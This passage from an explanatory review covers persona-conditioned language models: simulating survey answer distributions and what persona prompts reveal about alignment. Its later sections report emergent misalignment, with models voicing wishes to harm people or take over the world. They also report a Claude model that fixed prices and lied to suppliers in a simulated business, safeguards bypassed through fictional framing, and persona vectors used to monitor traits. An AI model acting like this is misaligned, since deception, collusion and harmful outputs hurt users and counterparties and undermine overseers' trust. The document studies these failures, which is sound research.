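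Forward KL differs from the log loss used in pre-training only by a constant, so the main change from pre-training is the data. Survey data link each answer to a group, which web text seldom does, and pollsters weight the results to represent the population. Training on only the most common answer in each group would teach the model to leave out less common answers, though it would be simpler.

### What the model learns from survey data

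Suh and colleagues' dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers. They trained four models on questions from the Pew Research Center and tested them on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the answers of 22 groups:

| Model | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
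| Llama-2-7B | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Spreading the probability evenly over the options gives a distance of 0.208, and the best prompt for Llama-2-7B did hardly better. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B did better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But even the best result is almost three times the distance of 0.033 that comes from sampling real respondents. Suh and colleagues also report that the improvement extends to groups left out of training.

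A model could improve on every group merely by learning how people in general answer surveys. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, provide a way to check. They fine-tuned seven models on answers from 46 countries in the World Values Survey, using the same loss, then replaced the country in the test prompts with a random one. The average Wasserstein distances for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

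| | Correct country | Random country |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.136 | 0.139 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.067 | 0.076 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 0.069 when the prompt named the correct country and by 0.060 when it named the wrong one. Across the seven models, 63% to 88% of the reduction remained with the wrong country, so most of the improvement has little to do with conditioning on the country. Training did increase the benefit of naming the correct country for Llama, from 0.003 to 0.009.

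Fine-tuning worked less well on new questions than on new countries. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical distributions, the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.88 for eight African countries absent from training when the questions were ones it had been trained on. On new questions it scored 0.78, both for these countries and for the ones in its training data. Cao and colleagues also found that the models' answers differed less between countries than people's do, with or without fine-tuning.

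These results are evidence that ordinary persona prompts do not already produce the right conditional distributions, because the same models did much worse before fine-tuning when given the same group names. With training, a model can learn to turn a group's name into a distribution, at least on questions like those in the test. Some of the information probably came from pre-training, since naming a country that was absent from the fine-tuning data still helped.

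### Correcting the total with human answers

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared training a model with correcting its results afterwards. They estimated Americans' average energy intake and their average answers to two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They simulated respondents in four ways: demographic personas, personas that also drew on past answers, fine-tuning on earlier answers from the same survey, and fine-tuning on SubPOP.

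Without correction, the average error ranged from 35% for fine-tuning on the same survey to 86% for SubPOP. A crude baseline, which used the previous day's intake for the diet question and random answers for the other two, had an error of 24%. The diet question is an unfair test of SubPOP, which contains only multiple-choice questions. But SubPOP's errors were also 45% and 33% on the two Pew questions, which come from the same panel as its training data. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 may explain a little of this error, because it would turn a correct 80/20 split into 88/12.

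The correction uses a small number of people whose real answers are known. The researchers simulate these people too and measure how far the model is off:

estimate = λ × (simulated average) + (real average of the small sample − λ × its simulated average)

Suppose that 60% of 10,000 simulated people agree. The model predicts that 61% of 100 real respondents will agree, but 52% do. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60% + (52% − 61%) = 51%. With λ = 0, the estimate is 52%, based only on the real respondents' answers. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

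With 100 human answers, the average errors fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%, mostly because of the human answers themselves. The average λ was 0.15 for the diet question and 0.30 and 0.05 for the two Pew questions, so the method gave the simulations little weight. Averaged over the three questions, adding simulated respondents made 100 human answers as precise as 101 to 107 would be alone. The best single result was equivalent to 114 human answers.

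Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The average error was 3.0% when they used 600 or more for fine-tuning, compared with 1.2% when they used 200 or fewer.

A correction to the total can make a group's estimate worse. The correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups examined, but women's error rose from 4.6% to 7.3% while men's fell from 13.9% to 8.7%. A single shift moves every group's estimate by the same amount, so it can't correct the gap between two groups. It also leaves the simulated answers unchanged, which matters if a researcher wants to ask follow-up questions.

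### Choosing and weighting the personas

Another approach leaves the model's weights alone and learns how often to use each persona. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, start with anonymous human texts, such as film reviews:

1. They group similar texts and have a model summarise each group as a persona, unless they already have a list of personas.
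2. They train a small network to give each persona a weight and, within each persona, to give each example text a weight. The best weights are those that make the human texts most probable.
3. To simulate a response, they draw a persona and then an example at random, according to the weights.
4. They put both in the prompt and sample the model's response.

The probability of response y to input x is then

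p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ p(y | persona k, example j, x)

where πₖ is the weight of persona k and Ωₖⱼ the weight of example j for that persona. This is the latent-persona formula with explicit personas and learned weights.

On IMDB film reviews, the distance between generated and real texts was 0.77, compared with 2.48 for the best competing method. This distance compares the average and spread of the texts' numerical representations. A classifier trained on the generated reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones scored 0.865, nearly as high as one trained on real reviews (0.877). The experiments covered reviews and news articles rather than survey answers.

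Fitting persona weights to a whole population's answers doesn't make each persona accurate. For example, a model might agree with a statement 90% of the time when prompted as a graduate and 20% as a non-graduate, when the real figures are 80% and 40%. If 30% of the population are graduates, the real total is 52%. The model would match that total with a weight of about 46% on the graduate persona, even though that weight and both personas' answers are wrong.

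The weights also depend on the input. This makes sense for reviews, because critics review more art-house films than other viewers do. But in a survey, the share of graduates can't change from one question to the next. Neumann and colleagues' strong test is based on this requirement, and *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* meets it by using one set of persona weights for all questions and updating them only when a user answers.

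Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, selected personas by their answers to a personality test. They wrote more than 160,000 personas from people's posts on blogs, Reddit and Twitter, and had a model take the test as each one. For each set of answers, they estimated how common it was among real people relative to the personas, and kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. They then sampled from these, favouring personas whose answers were closest to real people's. They report that the selected personas also matched real people better on several other questionnaires. But selection can't add answers that no persona gives, so if the model makes every persona agreeable, the selected group will still have too few disagreeable people.

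### Personas from behavioural records

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested whether records of real behaviour make better personas than demographic labels. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet each person's film reviews, purchases or survey answers, and had it write a persona and infer the person's demographics. For each demographic group, they picked the 30 matching personas whose demographics had been inferred most confidently. Answering as each persona, the model stated percentages for each question, and the researchers averaged them. Using stated percentages avoids the gap between the distribution a model states and the one its sampled answers produce.

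Most of these personas did worse than a prompt with a single attribute, such as "You are Male". The average total variation distances on the General Social Survey were:

| Information in the prompt | Distance |
|---|---|
| No demographics | 0.169 |
| One attribute | 0.151 |
| Persona from film reviews | 0.169 |
| Persona from purchases | 0.163 |
| Persona from a Pew survey on guns | 0.167 |
| Same, assigned to groups by true demographics | 0.154 |

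Wrong guesses about demographics put some personas in the wrong group, which explains much of the problem. Choosing the most confident guesses may also favour people who are especially typical of their group, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

Personas worked better when they came from the survey being simulated. Each one included a respondent's true demographics and their answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, these personas beat the single-attribute prompt in all three random splits (0.111 versus 0.131, 0.139 versus 0.147, and 0.153 versus 0.169). The gain is modest even though these personas contain far more evidence about a person than a sociodemographic prompt does.

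### Starting from the population's answers

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026), the model first estimates how the whole population would answer, and only then does each simulated person get an answer. The method has three steps:

1. The model states the percentage of the population that would choose each option.
2. A program scores how well each option suits each simulated person's profile.
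3. The program combines these scores with the population's percentages and assigns an answer to each person.

This takes one model call per question, however many people the simulation includes. Özkan compared the first step with the usual method of prompting a model separately as each person, using personas based on 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. Across four scenarios, the most popular option got 69% of the answers from separate personas but 36% in the percentages the model stated. This comparison doesn't establish that 36% is right.

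Real survey answers provide a better test. In three models, the stated percentages were closer to the survey answers than the personas' individual answers were, but they were too spread out. Their standard deviation was 26–37% above the human one, while that of the individual answers was 44–60% below it. An adjustment that preserved the average reduced the excess to 11%.

The method is much less convincing for subgroups. One model's subgroup estimates were less accurate than the national figures it recalled, and only 62% of the differences between subgroups were in the right direction. For a past Turkish election, the stated percentages were very close to the official result, and Özkan attributes this match to recall. Separate personas gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, compared with the 42.6% it received. The assignment step can spread a good national estimate over simulated people,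 but the differences between subgroups depend on the scores in step two.

### Combining attributes

Surveys rarely have enough respondents to train a model on every combination of attributes. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes PARADE, which learns a separate module for each attribute value, such as "female" or "aged 30 to 49". The modules use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

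They first train a shared module on survey questions with random answers, so that it learns the answer format but no opinions. They then train a module for each attribute on real respondents' answers, training the modules for a person's attributes together. To simulate a new combination of attributes, they add up the corresponding modules, with a learned weight for each kind of attribute. The prompt contains only the question.

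The reason for adding modules comes from Bayes' rule. If attributes are independent of each other among people who gave the same answer, then

P(answer | all attributes) ∝ Π P(answer | one attribute) / P(answer)^(m − 1)

where m is the number of attributes. Suppose 52% of everyone, 80% of graduates and 60% of women agree. The odds are then 1.08, 4 and 1.5, so the odds for graduate women are 4 × 1.5 / 1.08 ≈ 5.5, or about 85%.

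Real attributes often violate this assumption. If nearly everyone in a country has the same religion, knowing a person's religion adds little once you know their country, but the formula counts the same evidence twice. The learned weights can partly correct for this, but they can't represent an attribute that has opposite effects in different groups, for example if a degree made young people more likely to agree and old people less likely. Cao, Pan and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

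They tested PARADE on combinations of eight attributes that were absent from training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the World Values Survey:

| Method | Individual answers correct | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 37.5% | 0.265 |
| One LoRA module for everyone | 47.2% | 0.303 |
| PARADE | 47.6% | 0.169 |

The single module predicted individuals almost as well as PARADE but matched the distributions worse than a persona prompt did. PARADE improved both individual prediction and the match to the distributions. With eight attributes, an unseen combination may differ from a familiar one in only one attribute, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation. On a second dataset, a prompting method that uses backstories matched the distributions better than PARADE for one model.

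PARADE probably still gives almost no weight to some answers that people choose. Its KL divergence in the test above was 5.0, while an even guess over ten options can't have a forward KL above 3.3 bits. This inference assumes that Cao, Pan and colleagues measured KL in the same direction as Suh and colleagues' loss.

Even a model that matches every group in its training data can be incoherent. Suppose a proposal has 50% support among men, women, graduates and non-graduates alike, and a fine-tuned model reproduces these four figures exactly. It might still predict 80% support for each combination of sex and education. No population fits those answers, because male graduates and male non-graduates can't both have 80% support if men overall have 50%. The KL loss scores each group separately, so it wouldn't penalize this inconsistency unless the training data included the combinations.

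Fine-tuning can reduce coherence even as it improves fidelity, as it did in Neumann and colleagues' experiment. PARADE links combinations of attributes to single attributes, but its answers for the combinations may not average to the correct figure for each attribute unless the independence assumption holds.

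## What do persona-conditioned answers show about a model's alignment?

Researchers also use persona prompts to study whether a model is "aligned", which can mean at least two things: that its answers match the opinions of some group, or that it behaves as people intend and consider acceptable. In both cases, a persona prompt shows what the model can produce on request, but not what it produces without a persona.

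### Whose opinions a model reflects

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts OpinionQA among the widely used benchmarks of this kind.

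The readout is the token probabilities of the answer labels. The alignment score for one question is

alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's, with the options numbered from 1 to N. The overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose everybody in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends with "not at all". A model that always gives the second option, "a fair amount", scores 2/3, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Total variation distance would treat the two models as equally wrong.

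Without a persona, none of the models resembled the US public as closely as even the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. These are some of the scores for two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-003:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
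| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model, davinci, gave answers closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, gave answers closest to those of liberals and people with high incomes, but they were still further from liberals' answers than davinci's were. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of the probability on one option. For example, it put more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals were much more divided. Its answers were closer to the most common opinions of liberals and moderates than to the full range of their opinions, and on religion they were closest to those of conservatives.

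Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Their prompts identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the groups' answers, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

Even these gains are probably overstated. For each question, the score uses whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers, which nobody could pick without knowing those answers. In most cases, the scores also rose by a similar factor for every group, so part of the gain may have little to do with the group named. Researchers could check this by prompting a model as a Democrat and scoring it against Republicans' answers, much as Cao, Liu and colleagues did by swapping countries.

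### Why a random model can look moderate

A model can also seem close to a group because of how the score works. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income. Every model was substantially biased towards or away from the answer labelled "A", and the smaller ones were usually biased towards it. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

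To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options. The base models' answers were then split almost evenly among the options on every question. People's answers are often lopsided. For example, most people say no when a survey asks whether they have given birth in the past year.

A model that always picks "A" will split its answers 50/50 between two options if the researcher shuffles their order, so an even split doesn't show that the model treats the answers as equally likely in each prompt. In either case, its answers carry no information about the population.

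Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

An invented example shows what this does to alignment scores. With two options, the score is 1 minus the difference between the shares who agree. The last two columns give the scores of a model that answers at random and of one that agrees 70% of the time:

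| Group | Share who agree | Random model | 70% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 90% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Moderates | 55% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Liberals | 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The random model looks strongly aligned with moderates, although its answers have nothing to do with politics. Moderates are the most divided group, so a coin toss resembles them most. The 70% model also scores highest with moderates, but comparing it with the random model shows that its answers lean conservative. It scores 0.20 higher than the random model for conservatives, 0.10 lower for moderates and 0.20 lower for liberals.

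Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, and that all the models matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Compared with other groups in the same category, such as income or age, the groups closest to the base models have the most evenly spread answers, while widowed people and those over 65 have the least evenly spread.

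This explanation is convincing for the base models' results but less so for text-davinci-003, because a model that puts 99% of its probability on one answer isn't splitting its answers evenly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label biases could instead explain the apparent shift towards liberals, but this is unresolved because Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options.

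The census comparison also has a weakness: a bare question about health insurance includes no instruction to answer as a random American. A persona prompt specifies a population, so the answers may be more informative, but the same confound can affect them. If a persona merely makes an overconfident model's answers more even, the model's score will rise for every divided group, whether or not the persona names that group. Researchers who report alignment scores should therefore also report the score an even split would get.

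### Steerable and distributional pluralism

"Whose opinions does the model reflect?" combines two questions that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separate. A model is steerably pluralistic if, when given an attribute or perspective, it produces a response that faithfully reflects it. It is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely as that population to give each answer. (Sorensen and colleagues also define Overton pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question.)

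Of the pollster's graduates, 80% agree with the proposal. A model that always agrees when prompted as a graduate would probably pass a test of steerability, because it reflects a view that most graduates hold. It would fail a test of distributional pluralism for graduates, because it leaves out the 20% who disagree. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, scores steerable pluralism by the accuracy of single answers and distributional pluralism by the distance between whole distributions.

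OpinionQA's default scores are evidence about distributional pluralism with respect to the US public. Its persona scores test both steerability and distributional pluralism, because a model must respond to the group's name and also reproduce the disagreements within the group. A low score therefore doesn't show which property is missing. If a model's most probable answer changes correctly from group to group but has far too much probability each time, the model is steerable but not distributionally pluralistic.

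Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training usually makes a model's distribution of answers less like people's. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare models' answers with those of people in several countries. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from US answers rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after it. For Llama 2 13B, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. By comparison, the distance between American and Japanese answers was 0.26. The only exception in the study was GPT-3 on a personality test, and OpenAI hadn't documented well enough how the two versions of that model differed.

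The even-split problem applies here too. A base model that spreads its answers evenly will be closer to a divided public than a model that always gives one answer, even if the base model has no information about that public. So these results are good evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the base models represented Americans or Japanese people.

Testing steerable pluralism also requires more than counting correct answers, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how well models follow different organizations' decision policies. In one domain, models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organization's decision process. Similarly, a model that gives a Catholic persona conservative answers on every subject will often match Catholics' views on abortion. Questions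 on which most Catholics don't give the conservative answer would show whether the model has learned more than the stereotype.

A high score isn't always desirable. A distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match. Santurkar and colleagues therefore describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding misrepresented groups, and warn developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately.

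### Role-play and the Assistant

Alignment in its other sense concerns a model's dispositions, such as whether it deceives users or carries out dangerous requests. The persona a model adopts also affects what it does here. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters. In its account, which focuses on base models, the developer's prompt describes a character, and the model continues the dialogue with text that such a character might plausibly produce.

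Unlike a human actor, a model need not choose its role in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 Questions, in which a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has usually not selected one. If the player gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, it may name different objects, each fitting all its earlier answers. In the same way, the conversation gradually narrows down which character the model is playing, as in the latent-persona account. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice" behind its roles.

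However, post-training gives one character, the Assistant, a special status. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published on Anthropic's research blog, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. Its answers in unrelated conversations then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that someone who secretly adds security flaws to a program without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on these examples makes a malicious Assistant character more probable.

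Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose the Assistant has a 1% probability of being malicious, and a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to insert a flaw unprompted. Two independent examples of unprompted flaws would raise the probability of malice to 80%. If the user had requested the flaws, both kinds of programmer would insert them, so the probability would stay at 1%. These numbers are invented, but the prediction roughly matches what researchers found. The broad misalignment disappeared when they changed the training prompts to request insecure code explicitly.

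Other evidence comes from models' internal activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which use the activation steering described earlier. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can find a trait's vector from only a plain-language description of the trait. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and making things up. Researchers can use these vectors to steer the model, or to monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations lie in its vector's direction.

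Prompts, examples and training all move the activations along these directions, which supports the idea that training can shift a persona much as a prompt does. Wang and colleagues (2025) also found an activation pattern that strongly controls the bad behaviour in a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

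*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to a single direction in the activations. Marks and colleagues report that this direction also exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Steering a post-trained model away from the Assistant end of this direction makes its responses less like an AI assistant's. Deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations, such as emotional ones, can have the same effect. *The Assistant Axis* therefore calls the default position "somewhat fragile".

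### How complete is the Assistant theory?

If the Assistant character accounted for everything a chatbot does, developers could align the chatbot just by giving that character good intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it accounts for everything, and some of their results count against the simplest version of the theory.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a task the model tends to choose, and tails meant a harmful one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, it favoured whichever outcome led to the preferred task, while its base model was typically close to 50/50. The model was writing the user's words, so a theory that covers only the Assistant's words can't explain the result.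 The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or post-training may have given the model preferences that don't belong to any character.

A chatbot could also mislead people without any of its characters being dishonest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, but the user gets a misleading answer. Checking whether each character is honest would miss the problem, which comes from the mechanism that chooses between them.

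The theory is also hard to refute. Chatbots sometimes make errors that people rarely would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's limited ability to simulate a human-like character. This is reasonable, but if every strange behaviour can be explained as a poor performance of the Assistant, few observations could count against the theory.

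People infer who they are partly from what they have done and partly by reflecting on it. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* argues that this isn't best understood as narrowing down a fixed set of personalities, and that the same may apply to AI systems. If so, a list of the characters in the training text wouldn't be enough to predict what an AI becomes after it has reflected on itself.

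### What a villain's answers reveal

A model that gives cruel answers when prompted to play a villain has followed the instruction. Its training text includes many novels and films with villains, so the result shows that the model can portray one, not that it gives such answers by default. Shanahan and colleagues similarly say that when users provoke chatbots into threats and abuse, this is no evidence of a hidden entity with its own agenda.

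*LLM Persona Unlearning* defines the expression of a persona as the average score of a model's responses to a given question under a given system prompt. The same persona can score low under the default Assistant prompt and high when a prompt requests it. Post-training changes the model's default persona but does not remove its ability to express others.

The most useful extra evidence is how little context it takes to bring out the persona. Two models might both play a convincing villain on request, but one does so only when explicitly instructed, while the other also threatens users who mention that they had a bad day. A test that asks for a villain would score both the same, although only the second is dangerous in ordinary use.

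Researchers can measure how often a persona appears in ordinary conversations, and use the equation of Bigelow and colleagues to estimate how many examples give it even odds of appearing. They should also try several wordings, because answers depend heavily on how a prompt describes a persona. Emergent misalignment is more worrying than villainous answers to a prompt that requests a villain, because it appeared in response to questions that didn't ask for one.

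A villain persona can still expose a failure of alignment, whatever one concludes about the model's values. If a model refuses a dangerous request when a user makes it directly but helps when the user presents it as fiction, its safeguard depends on the framing.

### What good default answers leave out

Good answers without a persona are evidence about how a model behaves under the conditions tested. Suppose a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen conversations of one kind without a failure. The researcher can then be 95% confident that its failure rate in such conversations is below about 0.3%, because a model with that failure rate would get through all 1,000 only 5% of the time. The result sets no limit on the failure rate in longer conversations, in other formats, or after further training.

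Such changes can matter a lot. Post-trained models learn to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but in OpinionQA's multiple-choice format some refused to answer only 1% or 2% of the questions. *The Assistant Axis* found that the default persona can drift during a conversation even when nobody tries to change it.

Refusals of harmful requests also depend on the prompt. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, added a "Safety Monitor" persona to the system prompt. On one benchmark, a long description of this persona raised the share of attacks the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, while a minimal one raised it by only 8.9 points. They also found that models given further training on reasoning, with no safety examples in the data, refused none of the attacks, whichever persona the prompt gave them. The extra training seems to have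 removed the models' original safeguards, so a good score before it would not have predicted this result.

A claim that a model is generally safe therefore needs tests under real conditions of use, including long conversations, unusual formats, access to tools and any fine-tuning that customers do. Monitoring the model's activations could help find conversations in which it moves away from the Assistant persona. But distance from that persona doesn't measure harm, since a model playing a kindly grandmother has also moved away from it.

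### When "only conditioning" is no excuse

A prompt conditions everything a language model writes, in the weakest sense of "conditions". If someone objects that a misbehaving model was merely conditioned by its prompt to play a part, the same is true of a model that gives helpful answers, so the objection can't distinguish harmful outputs from helpful ones.

Role-play can have real effects. A threatening email reaches its recipient even if the model that sent it was playing a blackmailer. Shanahan and colleagues write that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" when a chatbot can act through its users or through tools such as email. A model can also misbehave in a role that isn't villainous. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a business with instructions to maximize profits, agreed with competitors to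 fix prices and lied to suppliers or customers in negotiations to reduce its costs.

The law of total probability gives a better way to judge the danger:

P(harm) = Σ P(context) × P(harm | context)

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 leads it into a persona that causes harm half the time. That makes 500 harmful conversations a day, even though the chatbot behaves well in 99.995% of conversations. The same persona would matter much less if it required a prompt that only researchers use, or if the chatbot could only write fiction.

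Showing that a conditioned behaviour is harmless requires evidence about how often the condition occurs, who can bring it about, what the model can do when it occurs, and how long the effect lasts. A prompt normally affects one conversation, but training affects every later user. Marks and colleagues consider the idea that fine-tuning is itself a form of conditioning, though they think it is probably too strong. Even if the idea is right, it would help explain emergent misalignment but wouldn't make it less serious.

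The explanation is still useful because, if certain contexts cause the behaviour, a developer can block or change them. For example, explicitly requesting insecure code in the training prompts prevents the wider misalignment without removing the code from the training data.

### When a persona scores lower on a test

Persona prompts can also reveal prejudice, but a low score alone is ambiguous. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average when answering as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person. On college chemistry, a religious persona scored 69% lower than a persona described only as "human".

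The answers often included explicit reasons. ChatGPT-3.5 sometimes refused to do mathematics, giving its persona's disability as the reason, and refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors. When Gupta and colleagues asked directly, the model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability.

The prompts may be part of the problem. One of the three included the instruction that the model's responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages the model to estimate how capable the group is. If the persona were an average person, a model that followed this instruction would get most college chemistry questions wrong, and that would be accurate simulation rather than bias.

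Another possible explanation, from later work, is that almost any persona can lower a model's accuracy. In the study by Hu and colleagues, expert personas reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal description and to 66.3% with a long one. These drops are not plausible evidence of prejudice against experts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that irrelevant persona details, such as a favourite colour, can reduce accuracy. A drop in accuracy when a persona is added is therefore weak evidence of bias against the group it describes.

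But neither explanation accounts for the main result of Gupta and colleagues. The disabled and able-bodied personas had the same instructions, so any general drop in scores from having a persona should affect both equally. Yet their scores differed significantly on 23 of the 24 sets of questions. Refusing to do mathematics because of a physical disability also reflects a stereotype.

Some of the other claims are less secure. Gupta and colleagues count a persona as showing bias if its score is significantly lower on at least one of the 24 sets. If chance alone produced a significant drop on 2.5% of the sets, 46% of personas with no real disadvantage would be counted as showing bias. That is close to the 42% of personas reported for GPT-4-Turbo, although the actual false alarm rate depends on the statistical test. Chance can't explain the results for disabled and religious personas on ChatGPT-3.5,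 where scores dropped on at least 83% of the sets.

Better evidence would come from comparing personas that differ only in the attribute of interest, with prompts that don't ask the model to imitate anyone's abilities. Researchers should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because the two may have different causes. Gupta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the refusals came from pre-training, post-training or a filter OpenAI had added.

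Even a clear bias in how a model plays disabled people doesn't show that it gives disabled users worse help. To test that, researchers must reveal the user's disability to the model while leaving it in its default role, as Weeber and colleagues did with gender, race and age.
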